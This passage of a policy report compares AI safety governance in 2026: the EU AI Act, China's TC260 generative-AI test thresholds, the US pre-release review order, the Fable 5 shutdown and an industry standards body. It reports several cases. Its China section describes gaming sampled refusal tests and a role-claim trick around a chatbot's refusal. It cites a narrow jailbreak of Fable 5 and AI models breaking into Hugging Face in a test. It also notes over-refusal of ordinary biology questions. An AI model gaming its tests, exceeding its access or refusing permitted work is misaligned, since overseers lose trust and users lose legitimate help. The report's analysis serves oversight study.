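By late 2026, much of the criticism was about enforcement. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. The complaint may be unfair to OpenAI, which did notify the AI Office, but the Office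 had depended on the company to tell it. In November, civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The answers to the August requests could settle some of these arguments, because they should show the AI Office how long each developer's external evaluators had with a model, which version they tested, and whether the developer changed anything because of what they found. If the Office published this information for both signatories and non-signatories, and did so again in a year, researchers would have the baseline that the code has lacked so far.

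## China's technical standard for generative AI services

China's national safety standard for generative AI is formally only a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would probably be unable to launch a public chatbot. Chinese law requires such services to register with the authorities, and the standard describes the tests that companies run when they register. In Europe, by contrast, a company can still sell its model if it refuses to sign the EU's code.

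### From draft measures to a national standard

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published strict draft rules for generative AI, which DigiChina, a Stanford University project, translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). The rules covered research and development as well as public services. They required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate" and companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. If a model produced forbidden content, the company had three months to retrain it so that it wouldn't do so again.

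The final rules, the Interim Measures, came out in July 2023 and took effect on 15 August. They apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, according to AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Companies must take "effective measures" to improve accuracy but no longer have to guarantee it. The CAC also removed the three-month deadline and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, although regulators can still suspend a service or impose penalties under other laws.

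*China's censors back down on generative AI*, from the German research institute MERICS, links these changes to objections from Chinese AI experts and to competition with the United States, which had restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Checking the truth of billions of pieces of training data would have been an enormous task. A company that started complying in April would have wasted much of its effort.

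The Interim Measures didn't specify how a company could show that its model was safe enough. TC260, a government standards committee, supplied the details in a technical document, TC260-003. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 Basic Requirements for Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) dates the two-week public consultation that preceded it to October 2023. A national standard based on the document followed in 2025.

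| Document | Date | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft measures | April 2023 | No |
| Interim Measures | July 2023, in force from August 2023 | Yes |
| TC260-003 | February 2024 | No |
| National standard GB/T 45654-2025 | April 2025, in effect from November 2025 | No, "recommended" |

TC260-003 describes its contents as requirements that providers "must follow", but it has no legal force of its own. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, notes that the draft national standard had a higher status than TC260-003 but was still not binding. The final version is also only recommended, as the "T" in its number indicates.

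### Registration as a gate

The Interim Measures require a security assessment and a filing from any generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers typical public chatbots and image generators. TC260-003 instructed companies to run its tests when they filed and to submit the results, and it gave regulators a reference for judging them. The 2025 standard has the same purpose.

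Scholars disagree about whether filing amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said that many companies only had to register their assessments with local officials. Matt Sheehan found that regulators did not accept a filing until they were satisfied with the model. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, is much closer to Sheehan's account. Companies first complete an older registration for algorithms, which is largely a formality. For a public generative AI product, they then give provincial officials test accounts, and may have to adjust the model several times before the officials are satisfied. No company formally fails, but some may spend a long time repeating these tests and adjustments.

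A chatbot company therefore follows guidance because it needs approval, as the American drug makers in Parrillo's study do. Foreign companies can't easily avoid the process. Apple has in effect had to use a Chinese partner's model for its AI features in China, and that model, Alibaba's Qwen3, has to pass the same tests, according to 9to5Mac.

Passing the standard's tests may not be enough, because officials also run their own tests. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that officials ask models about political topics and President Xi Jinping. Companies run the standard's tests themselves, so the officials' tests are the main independent check.

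By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that use an already filed model had registered with local offices. MLex (2026) reported a national total of 748 at the end of 2025, so many companies do complete the filing. But the regulator publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many companies gave up or how much models changed during the process.

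### The numbers

The exact requirements are in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a translation of TC260-003 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

| Test | Material | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A sample before and after collection | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, human check | At least 4,000 random items | At least 96% acceptable |
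| Training data, software check | At least 10% of all the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | At least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Companies should also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering. They should update the list every week and the question banks every month.

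The 2025 standard keeps these numbers but moves most of them to an appendix of reference methods, according to the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The 90% pass rate for answers and the 5% limit for data sources remain in the main text. On paper, companies already had some flexibility under TC260-003. They could use a different safety measure if they could prove it worked as well, and the 2,000-question minimum was worded as a recommendation.

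In practice, officials seem to want more than the written minimum. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells help with compliance, advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that gives higher figures of 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model will decline to answer. About half of the second group concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

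### Preparing a submission

Suppose a start-up has trained a chatbot to answer history questions and wants to offer it to the Chinese public. The results below are invented.

1. **Training data.** The start-up samples three websites and drops one because 7% of its content is illegal or unhealthy. Staff then read 4,000 random passages from the remaining data and reject 120, so 97% are acceptable. A software check of a tenth of the data finds 98.6% acceptable. Both results pass.
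2. **Answers.** The chatbot answers 1,000 questions from the start-up's own bank. Staff find a listed risk in 70 answers, which gives a pass rate of 93%. A software check of the answers also passes.
3. **Refusals.** The start-up tests 300 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 300 that it should answer. It needs three attempts to pass both tests.

| Invented results | Refused, of 300 it should refuse | Refused, of 300 it should answer | Outcome |
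|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 279 (93%) | 6 (2%) | Fails, too permissive |
| Second version | 294 (98%) | 24 (8%) | Fails, too cautious |
| Third version | 288 (96%) | 12 (4%) | Passes |

4. **Documents.** The start-up submits its assessment report, service agreement, rules for labelling data, blocked keywords and test questions. Under TC260-003, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance had to sign the report, though the legal representative could also fill one of the other roles.
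5. **Official tests.** Provincial officials try the chatbot through a test account. NetEase recommends showing a refusal rate of at least 97%, so the start-up's 96% might lead to another round of changes.

The start-up could avoid much of this work by building on a model that another company has already filed, because an application that calls such a model directly only needs to register locally.

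### Do pass rates raise the floor?

Under the NIST framework, a lender can choose its own pass mark after seeing its results. The Chinese standard does not allow this, and it also limits refusals. Without that limit, the easiest way to pass would be to build a chatbot that refused anything remotely sensitive.

The pass rates still allow bad results. The 90% rate is an average over all 31 risks, and a bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 about endangering someone's physical or mental health. A model could give a harmful answer to all 20 and lose only one percentage point. A model can also pass by luck. One that would refuse 94% of a large question bank has a slightly better than one-in-four chance of reaching 95% on a random sample of 300, and TC260-003 doesn't limit how many samples a company may draw.

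Companies can also train their models to the test, since they write the questions themselves. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but it doesn't require a separate set of questions the model has never seen. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a cottage industry of agencies that prepare chatbots for the test. The officials' own questions offer some protection because companies don't know them in advance.

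The standard doesn't require testers to try to trick the model. As Bit Wise points out, a chatbot could refuse a direct question about the Tiananmen Square protests but answer it when the user claims to be studying foreign misinformation. In practice, Chinese chatbots resisted such simple tricks, partly because companies also monitor conversations and usually close a chat after a refusal. The data requirements may be easier to evade. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could train on forbidden data and hide it from the regulator.

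The best evidence on what Chinese models do comes from Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each, in 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused far more often:

| Model | Share of questions refused |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% |
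| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% |
| Five non-Chinese models | 0% to 2.8% |

The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't fully explain it. Differences in training data can't either, because the Chinese models also refused to answer far more often than the others when asked in English.

ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models, and its version was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. This is consistent with the regulations having increased refusals, but it is one model from one company, and Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish cause. The study provides even less evidence about the effect of the numerical tests in TC260-003, because only DeepSeek was tested after that standard existed.

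DeepSeek refused less often than BaiChuan but gave completely inaccurate answers more often (about 22% compared with 8%). One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. A limit on refusals might encourage false answers, since they don't count as refusals, but comparing two companies' models isn't enough to show that it does.

There is some evidence that Chinese chatbots have stronger minimum protections against ordinary harms. Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* quotes a Wall Street Journal report on researchers outside China, who found that Chinese chatbots were often safer by some measures, with less violence and pornography and less risk of steering users towards self-harm. The findings don't separate the standard's effect from that of China's older internet controls, which already required companies to remove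 much of this content.

The regulator also continues to pressure companies after launch. According to Pan and Xu, it reported that during a campaign from April to July 2025, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and the company 360 improved its filters for political and pornographic content. If the report is accurate, companies did change their systems, but under direct enforcement.

### Content control and severe harms

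The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight involve content that violates "socialist core values", which includes subversion and separatism as well as terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine involve discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven affect the rights of others, including privacy and health. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. Refusal tests need to cover only the first two groups.

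The 31 risks don't include a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon or to escape its developer's control. TC260-003 did instruct companies, in one sentence, to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy or modify itself, write malware, or help create biological or chemical weapons, but it gave no test or threshold for any of these dangers. TC260 left this sentence out of the draft national standard in May 2024 and didn't restore it in the final version. The 2025 standard requires companies to check their models for backdoors and guard against attacks, but it sets no pass rate for either.

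The filing requirement also comes too late for some severe risks, because the Interim Measures don't apply to a model that a company develops and uses only internally. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a Chinese developer could have a similar accident long before it had to file anything.

Government institutes, universities and companies wrote the standard. Zhipu helped draft TC260-003, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu in drafting its successor. Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax are also among the Seoul signatories that haven't published a safety framework. They had a stronger commercial reason to care about the Chinese tests than about the Seoul commitments, because the tests affect whether they can launch a product.

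### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 takes severe harms more seriously in separate guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2024 and updated in September 2025. The framework discusses the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the possibility that people could lose control of AI. It recommends precautions for developers, service providers and users.

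The framework sets no pass rates, and companies don't have to show that they follow it when they file a chatbot. A developer that has never tested its model for help with weapons can therefore complete the filing. The framework may influence later standards that companies must pass, but there seems to be no public study of whether it has changed any company's tests. Researchers could look for new tests of weapons risks in Chinese developers' technical reports after September 2024, although the Seoul commitments, made four months earlier, could also explain any they find.

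## The 2026 US framework for government review before release

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its most powerful public model and got OpenAI to hold back a new one. Both events came within a month of an executive order that called for a voluntary system of review. In China, a company can't launch a public chatbot until officials accept its filing, but no American law gives officials that power over AI models.

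### How the order came about

Government testing of unreleased models used to depend on agreements between NIST and individual developers. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is responsible for the testing. The early agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, covered major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements didn't provide for telling the public about the tests. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026.

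By then the White House was worried about hacking. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company first gave it only to selected organisations. White House officials met technology companies and trade groups to discuss the danger. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), one early idea was for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments.

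President Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May, and the White House had invited top AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns.

The president signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, in private on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before other partners got it. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. It also adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. Little else changed. BGR's Sean Cooksey thought Sacks had succeeded in delaying the order but ultimately lost, because "practically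 the same document was signed anyway".

Developers also had input. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes ten weeks of close work, beginning in April, with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies as the government developed its approach.

### How the review works

The order's full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a process with four parts:

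1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks that measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a model has reached the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask about a model that is still in development.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners". The framework must include protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
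4. The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. These partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 September and to everyone else three weeks later, the government could have it from 2 August, 51 days before the public launch. The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage lasts.

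Classified benchmarks are harder to game than China's published tests, which agencies now coach companies to pass, because a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen. But the secrecy also means a developer can't be sure beforehand whether its model will be covered, and outsiders can't judge whether the threshold makes sense. US agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

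The order is narrower than most company safety frameworks because its threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. The order also doesn't set out what happens if the government finds a serious problem, and it rules out reading the section as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

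Breaking Defense (2026) nevertheless reported that there is "no opting-out of the NSA oversight", since the agency must run its benchmarks whether or not developers take part in the rest of the framework. That is convincing for models already on sale, which the NSA can presumably test like any other customer, but before release it still needs the developer to hand the model over. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review process will have gaps if major developers decline or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also notes that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

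### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The first big test of the government's intentions came on 9 June, a week after the order, when Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work, while Fable 5 went on general sale with much stronger safeguards.

Government testers had already tried to break those safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff spent a combined total of thousands of hours trying. None found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

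Amazon researchers then found a narrower way around the safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a directive under export controls, the rules that restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

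The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the workaround was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* described a method, found by Amazon and five other companies, that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic said the method got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. It found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. If that is right, the shutdown did little to slow attackers, who could have used another model, though Anthropic had a large financial interest in that conclusion.

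On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Also on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, but only to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. It had been previewing the model with officials for a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but hadn't expected limits this severe. According to Techopedia, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to warn against a public release without prior approval.

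OpenAI wrote that it was limiting access at the government's request and that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". It complied because it thought cooperation was the best route to a broad release within weeks. CAISI did more testing, and by 7 July the administration had approved a general launch, which OpenAI set for 9 July (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

| Model | What the company did or planned | What the government did | Effect on access |
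|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | General release on 9 June | Imposed export controls on 12 June | Unavailable for 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | Release to selected partners on 9 June | Imposed the same controls | Unavailable for at least 14 days, then restored first to American organisations |
| GPT-5.6 | General launch on 26 June | Asked for a limited preview | General launch 13 days later |

The government probably delayed GPT-5.6 by at most 13 days, since OpenAI might have staggered the launch anyway, as developers sometimes do. Anthropic staggered the launch of Mythos in April, before the order existed, and OpenAI slowed its later model Astra in August under its own safety framework.

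### What the reviews changed

Fable 5 is the clearer case of a review changing a safeguard. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

It is less clear whether this made anyone safer. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so the department's own testers seem to have rated the original safeguards more highly than the shutdown implied.

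The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable 5 harder to use for defending computer systems, which the executive order is meant to encourage. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reported that some users complained after the relaunch that the model also refused basic biology questions.

Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to assign staff to help the testers, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. Some of these commitments continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so the shutdown did not prompt all of them.

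The company also began drafting an industry scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
- how easy it is to find

A shared scale would be useful because developers and officials had no agreed standard for when to act. But according to Anthropic's account of the Amazon technique, other models could already do the same things, so the technique would score low on the first criterion. Anthropic is therefore helping to write a standard that would make the government's action against the company look excessive. Anthropic hopes the scale and its work with the government will become the basis for industry-wide rules.

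There seems to be no public account of what the extra tests of GPT-5.6 found or whether OpenAI changed any safeguard because of them. OpenAI assessed the model as better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and as below the "Critical" level in its framework. The limited preview may have given some companies time to fix their software before attackers got the model, but it also kept the model from every other defender for those 13 days.

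### What is known of the August framework

The June interventions came before the framework was finished. In July the government was still negotiating standards with the companies, according to a Financial Times report cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

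The next day, White House staff went over the framework with companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. It was unclear who the trusted partners were, or whether they could include foreign governments.

Three people familiar with the policy said that it would not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). It would concentrate on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The exemption makes sense as long as open models are less capable. However, a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did, but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. If an open model reached the NSA's threshold, testing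 it before release would matter more than testing any closed model.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition of groups from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework's text. Several senators also wrote to the administration for information. The White House had still not published the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by 13 October, when the policy analyst Adam Conner listed what remained unknown in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). His list includes which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House seems not to have published the text by early December.

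The White House accord that six companies signed in September covers private auditors and company boards, not government testing, so it doesn't fill the gap.

### Is it licensing in practice?

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But he argues that after the Fable 5 shutdown, OpenAI could hardly treat a request from the same officials as optional.

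The legal case against calling the framework a licence is strong. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created one without a statute. The export controls may also have had a weak legal basis. An essay for the Harvard Law Review calls the export regulations a strained fit. The obvious alternative was to add the models to the list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

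These objections protect a company only if it is willing to sue. Anthropic disagreed with the directive but complied. A lawsuit could easily have taken longer than the 19 days Anthropic needed to negotiate Fable 5's return. OpenAI had even less to challenge, because it had formally agreed to a request.

A firm could legally refuse a review. But after the export controls, developers, like drug companies, had reason to follow guidance because displeasing the government could lead to a costly delay. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. If so, the government first asked for the withdrawal and then ordered it, all within three days of the launch.

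The two cases allow a rough calculation. Cooperation cost OpenAI at most 13 days of general sales, and the shutdown cost Anthropic 19 days. If lost days were all that mattered, and p is the chance that refusing leads to a shutdown, a developer should cooperate when

19p > 13

or when p is above about 68%. The real threshold is probably much lower, since a shutdown also cuts off customers who have already built the model into their work. On the other hand, cooperation doesn't remove the risk. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that didn't prevent the shutdown.

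The government can also hurt a company in ways unrelated to a model's release. In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using the company's products. That dispute was about Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it isn't evidence about the review system, but it does show what the government can do to a developer that turns it down. Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could also have interfered with Anthropic's plans to sell shares.

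"Licence" fairly describes the GPT-5.6 case, because OpenAI waited for permission and got it. The Fable 5 case was closer to a product recall. Neither developer had what a licence applicant normally gets, such as a published standard to meet and a formal way to appeal. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

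OpenAI attributed its restrictions to the gap between the order and the finished framework, and hoped for a "repeatable process". The framework may have made reviews more predictable since August, or it may have made the June arrangement routine. The best test would be a case in which a developer released a covered model without a review, or over the government's objections, and faced no consequences. Outsiders might not recognise such a case, because the benchmarks that determine which models are covered are classified.

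## Whether voluntary frameworks favour established firms

The White House planned to share the details of its August review framework only with participating companies. Those companies can plan their next models around the process, while a start-up hoping to compete with them can't read the standard it may later have to meet.

Nonbinding guidance could help established firms in four ways:

- Compliance has fixed costs, such as writing a safety framework, and these take a larger share of a small firm's revenue.
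- Drafters often copy what the leading firms already do, so the leaders can comply at almost no extra cost.
- Firms with a seat at the drafting table can steer the wording.
- Firms that deal with regulators early learn what officials want before their competitors do.

Each problem needs a different remedy. Exempting small firms lowers their costs but gives them no say in the text, and publishing a secret framework doesn't make it cheaper to follow.

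### Raising rivals' costs

A large firm may welcome an expense that hurts its competitors more than it hurts the firm itself. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

In a hypothetical example, two companies sell the same AI service and each earns $15 a year per subscriber. Their customers begin to expect a safety framework with an annual outside audit, which costs $2 million regardless of the company's size.

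| Invented figures | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Annual profit before the framework | $150 million | $1.5 million |
| Annual cost of the framework | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cost per subscriber | $0.20 | $20 |
| Annual profit after the framework | $148 million | −$0.5 million |

If the small firm closes and all its customers move to the large one, the large firm earns another $1.5 million. That is less than it spends on the framework, so it would still prefer to have no framework at all. But if two such competitors close, it earns another $3 million and comes out $1 million ahead. The large firm gains overall when

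n × m > F

where n is the number of customers it picks up, m is its profit on each, and F is its own extra cost. A firm that already ran the audits has no extra cost, so it gains from losing even one competitor. Fixed costs therefore help incumbents most when the text copies what they already do.

The framework may still be a good idea. A small developer's model can help someone write malware just as a large developer's can, and the public may be better off without a product whose maker can't afford to test it. The small firm can also refuse to follow a voluntary framework, so the $2 million matters only if customers, courts or officials come to expect compliance.

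Fixed costs probably matter less for frontier developers. A company that can pay for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations can also pay for a few lawyers and auditors. A mid-sized company selling a specialised model to hospitals would find them harder to afford.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The best measurements of this effect come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators began to enforce on 25 May 2018. It made handling personal data more expensive and legally riskier.

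Websites rely on outside vendors to show advertisements, host content and count visitors. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 of the world's top websites before and after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began. Within a week, websites had cut the number of vendors they used for EU residents by 15%. They were more likely to drop small vendors, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%.

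Economists usually measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares, so a 17% rise in concentration can reflect a smaller change in market shares than it suggests. If one vendor held 20% of a market and thousands of tiny ones shared the rest, a 17% rise would take the leader's share to about 21.6%.

Most of the increase came from vendors that use personal data, particularly Facebook and Google. MediaPost, describing an earlier version of the study, reported that websites cut advertising vendors the most, from an average of 4.35 to 3.29. Johnson and colleagues (2020) suggested in a presentation that large vendors have more resources for compliance, and that websites may prefer them because their products are better.

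Regulators hardly had time to punish anyone in that first week. Websites dropped vendors out of caution, and small firms lost business as a result. The change had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

Other research on the GDPR is mixed. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review, describes work that found large technology firms gaining share in advertising and analytics while small firms lost it. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large effect on tracking in British mobile apps, where Google and Facebook remained dominant.

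The GDPR helped newcomers in one market, the software that websites use to ask visitors for consent. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) followed 11,819 websites, some of which used this software from outside suppliers. Before the GDPR, Iubenda supplied more than 40% of those that did. Cookiebot and OneTrust then entered the market and quickly eroded its lead. A safety standard could create a similar opening for new AI auditors, though Google also entered the consent market in 2020 and became the second-largest supplier among the world's top million websites.

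The GDPR is an imperfect guide to voluntary AI frameworks because it is binding law with heavy fines. A framework that firms are free to ignore should have a weaker effect. A website can also remove an advertising vendor in an afternoon, while a bank that has built its software around one AI model would find it much harder to switch. The closest parallel would be businesses dropping small AI suppliers that lacked a recognised safety certificate, but nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

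### The standards body planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says the body he proposed would be funded by industry and overseen by the federal government, and that its reviews would be voluntary at first but could become a condition for selling a model. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

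Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are modelling their planned standards authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that makes and enforces rules for American brokers. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the AI version would have no government oversight.

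The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order stalled inside the administration. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as its founders tentatively call it, would do four things:

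- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises
- accredit auditors

The founders have considered well-known outsiders to lead the body, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. A respected chair would give the body credibility, but it matters more who appoints the board and whether the founders can outvote everyone else, and neither is public.

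The founders also hadn't settled who could join, what would happen to a company that broke the rules, or whether the body would run its own tests alongside CAISI's. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments. But the body would set the thresholds for when a model needs assessing, so these developers could later face a standard their competitors had written. According to 李, some people in the industry fear this would create a barrier to entry.

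The companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and they don't seem to have announced a launch by early December. The White House has given the accord's signatories until 31 December to appoint outside auditors, so the companies may have to choose auditors before the new body can accredit any.

An early start could still give an industry body's founders lasting influence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would create a federal regulator for advanced AI. Two, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent organisations to verify models. If Congress passed either, an industry body that already accredited auditors would be well placed to keep that role.

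### Antitrust concerns

Antitrust law treats an agreement on how to test models very differently from an agreement to release them more slowly. Shared tests can help customers compare products, while an agreement to slow releases restricts what they can buy. Most of the dispute in autumn 2026 was about a slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for antitrust permission for rivals to coordinate a slower pace of development.

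Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, responded with his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that by October the administration was calling the exemption request "moat-digging". Some senators had nevertheless tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

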